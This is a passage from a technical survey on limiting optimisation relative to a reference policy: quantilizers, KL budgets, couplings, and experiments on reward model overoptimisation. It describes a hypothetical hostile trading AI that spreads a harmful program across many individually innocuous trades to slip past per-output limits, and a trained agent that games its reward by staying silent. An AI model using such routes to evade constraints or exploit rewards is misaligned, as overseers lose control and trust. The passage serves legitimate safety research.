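A model can assume that penalties add up without treating each decision in isolation. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to a Markov decision process (MDP), which is defined by a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The proxy reward and the unknown penalty each depend on the current state and add up over time, with later steps counting for less.

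Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with the same discount for later steps. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it maximises

average reward − η · max over s of [ Z_π(s) / Z_ρ(s) ]

where η is the weight on the worst-case penalty. As with a single decision, the worst penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor, so the expected penalty is at most that factor times the reference's.

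This limit stays the same however many steps the policy runs. If the reference spends 2% of its time near a staircase and the largest ratio is 3, the optimised policy spends at most 6% of its time there. A limit on action probabilities doesn't guarantee this, because small changes in actions can accumulate. In a simulation of blood glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies with similar action probabilities produced vastly different glucose levels, and that limiting the change in visits to states prevented this.

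Additive costs also make the best policy practical to calculate. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, finds it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time spent in each state taking each action, and the constraints keep these shares consistent with how actions move the system between states. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, although the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

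A limit on visits can still block good behaviour along with bad. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a different method, compared three policies in each of four small grid-based simulations: a safe one, one that exploits the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. It tested whether any weight on the KL divergence from the safe policy's visits would rank the third policy above the other two. In two of the simulations, no weight did so in any of ten training runs. In the other two, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the simulation and on how the policies chose their actions. These results are for a KL penalty, not Kosoy's maximum ratio, but either limit can fail when a real improvement takes the system further from the reference's usual states than an exploit does.

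The larger problem is that an additive penalty ignores combinations of visits. Designers can partly fix this by letting the state record more of the past, since what the state records determines which combinations of outputs the guarantee covers. If the state includes the trading record so far, an additive penalty can apply to states whose record contains the hostile program, and the limit on visits then covers them. Twenty trades give about a million possible final records, which a computer can list, but a million trades give 2^1,000,000, which is far too many. If the state records the entire history, each history is its own state, and limiting the ratio of visits is the same as capping the joint distribution.

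### Independence, limits on total correlation and prescribed couplings

**Required independence.** Designers can require outputs to be independent given the input:

π(y₁,…,yₙ | x) = Πᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ | x)

To enforce this, they can give each copy of a system its own random numbers, no shared memory and no way to exchange messages. If each copy's output distribution also matches the reference's for every input, and the reference's outputs are independent too, the joint distributions are identical. The guarantee for an exact match then extends to costs that combine the outputs.

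Small departures from the reference still multiply, as in the two games, and the copies can no longer cooperate. Independence is also hard to secure when copies share information. If twenty copies read the same market report and all follow it, they will all sell whenever the report is bad, even though their choices are independent given the report. Designers would have to count the report as part of the input x and limit the ratios for each report separately. Separate random numbers have no effect on a policy that doesn't use randomness. Taylor's trading AI could write its program without memory or messages if it had learned the program during training and could read the time.

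**A limit on total correlation.** Designers can permit some dependence by capping the total correlation, C(π) ≤ τ. If each of the n outputs also has a KL divergence of at most κ from the reference, the identity limits the joint divergence to τ + nκ. This gives the same guarantee as a KL budget of τ + nκ, but designers can set separate limits on how much each output may change and how much the outputs may depend on each other.

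Such a limit does not distinguish harmful from useful dependence. In one of Cook's test cases, four draws are made without replacement from a population of four As and four Bs. Their total correlation is 0.114 bits, and the dependence makes long runs rarer, lowering the probability of drawing four As from 6.3% to 1.4%. A safety designer might welcome this dependence, yet it counts against the limit. Total correlation is also hard to measure. Twenty yes-or-no outputs have about a million possible combinations, and no sample could cover the combinations possible in long texts.

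**A prescribed coupling.** Another option is to specify the dependence exactly, by choosing a coupling of the copies' outputs. For outputs that have a natural order, such as doses or prices, designers can describe the coupling with a copula, which is a joint distribution C of ranks between 0 and 1:

P(Y₁ ≤ y₁,…,Yₙ ≤ yₙ) = C( F₁(y₁),…,Fₙ(yₙ) )

Here Fᵢ(y) is the probability that output i is at most y. To apply the rule, designers draw the ranks from C themselves, and each copy of the system returns the output at its assigned rank. Optimisation can change each copy's marginal distribution but not the relationship between the ranks.

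Suppose optimisation raises each of two copies' probability of selling from 50% to 60%. Both sell 36% of the time if their ranks are independent, 60% if they share the same rank, and 20% if their ranks are opposite. The designers know these figures in advance because they chose the coupling.

This method requires full control over the system's randomness and an ordering of the outputs, which is arbitrary for text. Like required independence, the coupling has no effect when a policy produces one output with certainty, because every rank then leads to that output.

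The table applies all seven approaches to the twenty traders, whose reference probability of all selling is about one in a million.

| Approach | Limits | Highest probability that all twenty sell |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the joint distribution | ratio of at most 2 for every sequence | 1.9 in a million |
| Cap at each step | ratio of at most 1.1, given earlier trades | 6.4 in a million |
| Lifetime KL budget | 1 nat | about 9.5% |
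| Additive costs | ratio of at most 1.1 for each marginal | 55% |
| Required independence | ratio of at most 1.1 for each marginal | 6.4 in a million |
| Limit on total correlation | 1 nat, with matching marginals | about 8.7% |
| Prescribed coupling | ratio of at most 1.1 for each marginal | 6.4 in a million with independent ranks, 55% with identical ranks |

The high figure for additive costs is not a flaw if the costs really are additive, because twenty copies that sell at the same time then cost no more than twenty that sell at different times.

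### The reference must specify dependence too

All these calculations assume that the reference's outputs are independent. But people coordinate, read the same news, follow the same professional guidelines and copy one another, so twenty independent draws from a model of one person miss the dependence between the outputs of twenty people.

Suppose that the share of people who sell varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. A randomly chosen person still sells half the time, as before, but the probability that twenty people all sell on the same day is 1/21, or 4.8%. With this group as the reference, a joint cap of 2 allows the trading systems to all sell at most 9.5% of the time. With the independent reference, the same cap allows this at most 1.9 times in a million. The limits differ by a factor of 50,000, although each trader sells half the time under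 both references.

When the reference's outputs depend on each other, the identity needs another term:

KL(π‖ρ) = total correlation of π + Σᵢ KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ) − E_π [ ln( ρ(y₁,…,yₙ) / Πᵢ ρᵢ(yᵢ) ) ]

The last term subtracts dependence that the reference shares. For the copies that all buy or all sell, it removes 15.6 of the 19 bits of total correlation, leaving a divergence of 3.4 bits from the human group.

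Persistent behaviour also adds less divergence when the reference's outputs depend on each other. Relative to independent coin tosses, a policy that always sells diverges by 0.69 nats per trade, or 693 nats over 1,000 trades. If the reference is the varying group, each sale makes further sales more likely, so the same policy diverges by 3.0 nats over twenty trades and only 6.9 nats over 1,000. Its average divergence per trade falls from 0.15 to 0.007 nats, although its behaviour hasn't changed. For a similar reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers who fine-tune language models to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token, since a policy can diverge once to switch to a simple pattern and then continue it with little further divergence.

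Either reference can lead to mistakes. An independent reference penalises harmless coordination. If twenty hospital assistants all recommend the same drug out of two equally good ones so that the pharmacy needs to stock only one, they diverge from independent choices by the same 19 bits as the traders who sell together. A reference with strong dependence permits both the assistants' agreement and the traders' joint selling.

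Data can help specify the dependence only if it records people acting in groups, because records of one person at a time show the marginals but not coordination. Even good group data may include nothing equivalent to a million copies of one system with the same learned habits. For language models, the reference already specifies how the tokens within a text depend on each other. Across separate conversations, ordinary sampling makes the answers independent given the prompts, so developers who compare conversations with such a reference assume independence, even if they don't intend to.

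### Is there a condition between the joint and the additive one?

Taylor ended her post by asking for a condition weaker than limiting every cost function on sequences but stronger than limiting only additive ones. The condition should allow something like independent quantilization and forbid the trading AI that writes a program.

Nobody appears to have answered Taylor's question. No post on LessWrong's quantilization list has a title that addresses it, and no answer has turned up elsewhere. Kosoy's work develops the additive case. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* helps frame the problem by making the guarantee depend on which hidden rewards designers consider possible. In that framing, Taylor's question is which class of cost functions to guard against.

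One natural class of costs consists of sums of terms that each depend on at most m outputs. Additive costs have m = 1, and unrestricted costs on a sequence of n outputs have m = n. Independent quantilization multiplies the expected value of any such cost by at most (1/q)ᵐ, because the caps on the m outputs in each term multiply. With q = 50% and m = 3, the factor is 8, even over a million decisions. This class lies between Taylor's two conditions and allows independent quantilization. But restricting costs to this class does not forbid the program, because any three of the hostile AI's trades also have a joint ratio of 8. The restriction only assumes that no harm depends on more than three trades.

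At q = 50%, an independent quantilizer always makes the more profitable trade, so once the market data are known, its sequence of a million trades is certain. The hostile AI's sequence is also certain, and the coin would produce either sequence with the same probability. Any condition that uses only these probabilities and treats buying and selling alike in every minute must therefore allow both systems or forbid both.

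Averaging over possible markets can distinguish the independent quantilizer from the hostile AI. If price movements are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the quantilizer's sequences of trades, averaged over markets, have exactly the same distribution as the reference's, while the hostile AI writes the same program in every market. A cap of 2 on each trade given the market, and a cap of 2 on each whole sequence averaged over markets, would then allow the quantilizer and forbid the program.

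This combination works only under narrow conditions. If buying is more profitable in 51% of minutes instead of 50%, the quantilizer's million trades diverge from the coin by about 290 bits, which exceeds any practical cap on whole sequences. The averaged cap also covers only harms that depend on the trades alone. If the other computer used the price history to decode the record, the AI could encode the program differently in each market. Its trades would look like coin tosses on average, but the other computer would decode the same program every time.

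## Experiments with trained models and published training practice

Most experiments on constraints relative to a reference policy measure how useful a policy is, on average, after training against a proxy reward, which is simpler than measuring how its outputs depend on each other. They show that too much optimisation makes a policy less useful, and that a KL penalty may do little to prevent this. They provide almost no evidence about harms as rare as H, the one-in-a-million output in the running example, because none of them tests for outputs that rare.

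### True reward against KL divergence

Later work on this subject starts from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring a true reward normally takes many human judgements, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

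With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data (this β is not the weight of a KL penalty). Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

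The gold score fell under best-of-n even though best-of-n caps every probability ratio at n. Such a cap limits how much expected loss can grow, but it does not ensure that the average true reward improves. The fall also shows that the proxy's error is not just independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score. Gao and colleagues prove that with such noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score.

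Most of the reinforcement learning experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The paper warns that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so two methods with equal KL budgets may not have optimised equally hard.

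These results come from older policies in the GPT-3 family, but later studies have extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 replacing gold scores. These methods often exploit answer length, but correcting for it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

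Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. The term with K is the familiar square-root law. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ · √(2 ln N) above average.

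Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law fit with an R² between 97% and 99%, better than linear or square-root growth with the amount of data.

Under this law, the useful KL budget grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Even if every response were a candidate for every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support only about 13 nats, and doubling the data would add 0.7. Raising the useful budget from 10 to 20 nats would require increasing the number of comparisons from about 11,000 to about 240 million. The formula levels off at large budgets instead of falling, so it describes the gain developers can hope for but not the damage from exceeding the useful budget.

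### Small tests of quantilizers

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that left out part of the goal:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | how far right the car is | reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | how far the robot leans forward | staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | game score | score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

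To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

The maximising agents achieved high proxy rewards but low true rewards in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q were not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in Video Pinball, the only task where quantilizers have a theoretical guarantee.

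Lack of data may be part of the explanation, since the top 1% of demonstrations amounts to about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on a few episodes also may exceed the cap that an exact quantilizer would stay within. In Hopper, Carey's networks moved each joint by the average of the predicted movements instead of sampling one, which made their choices deterministic. The proof of the cap requires randomness, so the guarantee does not cover the policy that produced the study's best result.

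The best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues are a larger test of a close relative.

### A teacher that learns to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues tested in 2024 whether their theorem about learned references has any counterpart in a real language model. Mixtral played both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, with Mixtral as it was before this training as the reference. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

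They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but could not find a setting that worked. A low penalty stopped constraining the agent once it had found a rewarding strategy, and with a high one the agent never started to improve. They therefore built a network that cannot exceed a given total KL divergence per episode, and gradually raised this limit during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with a final limit of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

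The agents with a 20-nat limit learned to send empty messages. A student who receives an empty message tends to send one back, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. Each reply is rewarded separately and empty replies use almost no tokens, so an agent that stays silent can collect many rewards in one episode. The agents used much of their limit on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to further empty messages, so each one used very little of the limit. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. The agents with a 10-nat limit could not change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but they used nearly all of their limit to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

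Cohen and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Which it judged better | Which it judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | base model, 88.7% of the time | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

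The margins of error range from 2 to 5 percentage points.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does in only one of about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, as their theory predicts.

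The share of empty messages did not fall in longer episodes, even though spreading the same total divergence budget over more tokens lowers the average per token. It stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, which would look harmless to a developer who monitored only that figure.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can find and use the kind of switch the theorem describes, one that adds little divergence from the reference policy. But it does not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies require little divergence because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for a different reason, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The exploit was also easy to find and harmless, and Mixtral is now several generations old.

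### The tails of reward models

The proof that a small KL budget permits unlimited proxy reward applies only if rewards are heavy-tailed. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling.

They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B, which resembles a real reference policy much more closely than random tokens do. They compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and calculated the Hill estimator, a statistic that levels off if the tail follows a power law. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for the Llama texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

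Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a search that altered tokens to raise Starling's reward. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain about 0.02 in average reward. This is very inefficient, because the same divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed.

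These checks make the catastrophic case less likely for these two models, but neither method is good at finding the outputs that matter most, which would combine a very high reward with a probability that is low but not astronomically so. An output with a probability of one in a million has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16,000 samples, and the search selected for high rewards however improbable the text. Light-tailed rewards also do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider the alternative unusual.

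Many newer systems learn from programs that check whether an answer is correct. A pass-or-fail reward is bounded, so it cannot have a heavy tail, but a policy can still exploit mistakes in the checker.

### Limiting the states a policy visits

In a task with many steps, small changes to each action can lead to a very different outcome. Suppose the reference policy moves up or down by one unit at each step with equal probability, and the optimised policy moves up 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the optimised policy is at least 100 units above its starting point about half the time, while the reference gets that high in fewer than one run in 1,000.

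Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit, instead of the KL divergence between their action probabilities. One of their proofs shows why this penalty reacts strongly to unusual states. For any combination of state and action, the divergence is at least the squared change in its share of visits divided by its share under the reference policy. The same calculation for the final positions in the example gives a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

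The blood glucose simulation from the previous section supports this proposal. The experiments measured success by average true reward, so they address ordinary reward hacking, in which the whole policy drifts into bad behaviour, and not isolated failures. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* later turned a bound of this kind into a training objective.

The contrast depends partly on what developers measure. The total KL divergence over the 1,000 steps is 5 nats, which would be noticeable. A language model's state is the text so far, and the KL divergence of the whole text already sums the changes at every token.

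### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

Na and colleagues (ICLR 2026) replaced the KL penalty in RLHF with one based on the Wasserstein distance. At each token, the penalty compares the next-token probabilities of the trained and reference policies. The distance between two tokens is the distance between their embeddings in the reference model, so switching to a near-synonym adds little to the penalty.

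Calculating the exact distance would mean solving a large optimisation problem for every token. Na and colleagues instead add a term that favours spread-out couplings, which lets a computer solve the problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table. The solution gives a penalty for each possible next token, and training subtracts a multiple of this penalty from the reward. To save time, the method treats all but the 512 nearest neighbours of each token as infinitely far away. It also keeps only the 128 most likely tokens from each policy, plus the token the policy chose, and groups the rest together. Each training step takes 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

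In the main tests, they trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma to write summaries and hold conversations, and GPT-4 compared the results. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma to write code:

| Measure | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the model before reinforcement learning | 84.8% | 92.4% |
| Conversations: win rate against the model before reinforcement learning | 82.8% | 85.2% |
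| General conversation (the MT-Bench test) | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| Programming problems solved at the first attempt | 8.3% | 8.8% |

In direct comparisons, the Wasserstein version beat the KL version 61% of the time on summaries and 62% on conversations. On summaries with a larger Gemma model, the Wasserstein version won only 53% of the time. Reducing the number of rescaling rounds in the approximation from 10 to 5 cut the win rate on summaries from 61% to 33%.

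All of these tests measure average quality. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, repeated five times, and in the conversation tests, GPT-4 judged helpfulness. A harmful behaviour that occurred in 1% of answers would have an 8% chance of not appearing in any of the 250, and would hardly change the win rate if it did appear. The results therefore do not show whether the method makes dangerous near-synonyms more common, which is the main concern about a Wasserstein limit.

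The tests also do not show that the new penalty keeps a policy closer to its reference. Na and colleagues tuned the weight of each penalty separately, reported the best result, and found that the Wasserstein penalty tended to be more lenient than the KL penalty. Some of the improvement may come from letting the policy move further in harmless directions, as the method intended, but win rates cannot be used to distinguish harmless from harmful movement.

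The same tests included a chi-squared penalty, calculated on next-token probabilities rather than on visits to states. It beat the KL penalty 54% of the time on summaries but 34% on conversations, so its theoretical advantages did not consistently lead to better answers.

### Comparing whole distributions of harm scores

Chittepu and colleagues come closer to testing rare harms. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then limits the average harm score. That average can be low even if a few answers are very harmful, so RAD compares the whole distribution of harm scores with the reference policy's.

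The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that for every threshold, the optimised policy exceeds it no more often than the reference does. Equivalently, if developers rank each policy's answers by harm score, the optimised policy's score is no higher at any rank. Let Q_π(s) and Q_ρ(s) be the two policies' harm scores at rank s, where s runs from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful). RAD requires

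∫₀¹ w(s) · max{ 0, Q_ρ(s) − Q_π(s) } ds ≥ κ

The weights w determine which ranks matter most, and κ is the required improvement. The weights can count all answers equally or only the most harmful 10%, whose average score is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

This requirement is weaker than dominance because it adds up improvements and ignores ranks where the policy got worse. Suppose that RAD counts only the worst 10% of answers and requires an improvement of 10. A policy could raise the scores of the worst 1% of all answers by 500 and lower the rest of the worst 10% by 12. The formula would give 10.8, which meets the requirement, even though the average score of the worst 10% would rise by about 39. Chittepu and colleagues state that the formula does not by itself certify dominance. They report that by the end of training there are typically almost no ranks where the policy scores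 higher than the reference.

They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times for each choice of weights. They kept the usual KL penalty and added RAD's constraint to it. The table gives the share of answers that the trained harm model classed as safe, along with results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful.

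| Model | Safe answers | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, weight around the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, worst 10% | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

Two of these four versions produced a smaller share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, so the benefit depends on the weights. The version that counts the worst 10% of answers had a lower average harm score than Safe RLHF within that group, but a higher average harm score over all answers and lower helpfulness scores from the reward model.

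RAD therefore measures part of the tail, but not a very rare part, because an output with a probability of one in a million makes up only one part in 100,000 of the worst 10%. The first set of results also relies on the harm model that guided training, so it cannot reveal harms that this model does not detect. HarmBench avoids this problem because it uses a separate judge and new prompts, and RAD's advantage over Safe RLHF is small on this benchmark.

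### The KL penalty in published recipes

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly use proximal policy optimization (PPO) or a newer variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that PPO usually trains an extra part of the network to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Both methods can include a KL penalty, but recipes differ in how they weight it, how they average it and which policy they use as the reference.

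Some published methods keep the reference policy fixed during training. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with scientific peer review, freezes the model from the previous training stage and penalises divergence from it with a weight of 0.1, the same weight that Chittepu and colleagues use. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst research, also uses the model from its previous stage as the reference, to prevent damaged language, drifting formats and answers that exploit the reward.

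*CatalyticMLLM* divides the KL estimate by the length of the answer. Cohen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this weakens the penalty for switching to an exploit when the answer is long. If a model diverges by 10 nats to make the switch and adds no further divergence, the penalty is based on 0.1 nats for an answer of 100 tokens, but on only 0.01 nats for an answer of 1,000.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the original GRPO measured KL divergence from a reference such as the supervised model, and that iterative versions can use the current policy instead. Its own GRPO experiments mostly train models from scratch, so there is no earlier model to serve as a reference. They penalise divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers, with a weight of 0.04.

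Resetting the reference policy at each training stage weakens the guarantee. Suppose that each of three stages has a budget of 1 nat, measured from the previous stage's policy. Within these budgets, the first stage can raise the probability of H from one in a million to 9.5%, the second to about 68%, and the third to 100%.

Gao and colleagues left out the KL penalty in most of their runs. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task, and its error rate rose during training. This result shows that a penalty can keep training stable, but not that it prevents harm, since the reference was only the latest snapshot of the same policy. The paper's new method does not need an explicit penalty for stability, although it includes one, with a weight of 0.001, for a set of school mathematics problems.

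Such small weights provide little protection against rare outputs. With a fixed reference and a reward between 0 and 1, the implied cap on the optimal policy's probability ratios rises from about 22,000 at a weight of 0.1 to e¹⁰⁰⁰ at 0.001, which is no limit in practice. GRPO loosens the limit further when it divides scores by their standard deviation. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the differences between scores.

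These recipes all come from academic papers, and the largest developers may do something different.

### Clipping against the previous policy

PPO and GRPO also limit how far a policy can usefully move in one update. *KARL* (2026), a method for reducing false statements by language models, uses both this limit and a KL penalty. For each answer, it calculates w, the ratio of the answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy just before the update. It then maximises

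min{ w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A }

where A is the answer's advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If an answer has a positive advantage, making it more likely raises the objective only until w reaches 1 + ε.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the KL penalty to a reference as similar in spirit to clipping, because both discourage large changes. But training replaces the policy in the denominator of w after every round, so clipping limits how much the policy changes per round but not how much it changes in total. With ε = 0.2, an output that becomes 1.2 times as likely in each round can go from a probability of one in a million to near certainty in 76 rounds.

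Even within a single round, a ratio can exceed the clipping limit. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further, but updates driven by other answers can still carry it past the limit, and clipping does not act on answers that the policy did not sample. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) clips each token separately, so small changes can multiply into a very large ratio for the whole answer.

The KL penalty in *Multi-Task GRPO* uses a separate reference policy, but training estimates it from sampled tokens too. For each token, it calculates u − ln u − 1, where u is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. This quantity is never negative, and its average over the policy's tokens equals the KL divergence. However, if the policy produces H 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain H, so the rest contribute nothing to the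 penalty for H.

PPO's clipping, which limits each update, may slow drift from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues observed that clipping made divergence from that policy grow much more slowly, and that it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, for reasons they could not explain. However, if developers drop the KL penalty and keep only clipping, the training objective no longer refers to the initial policy.
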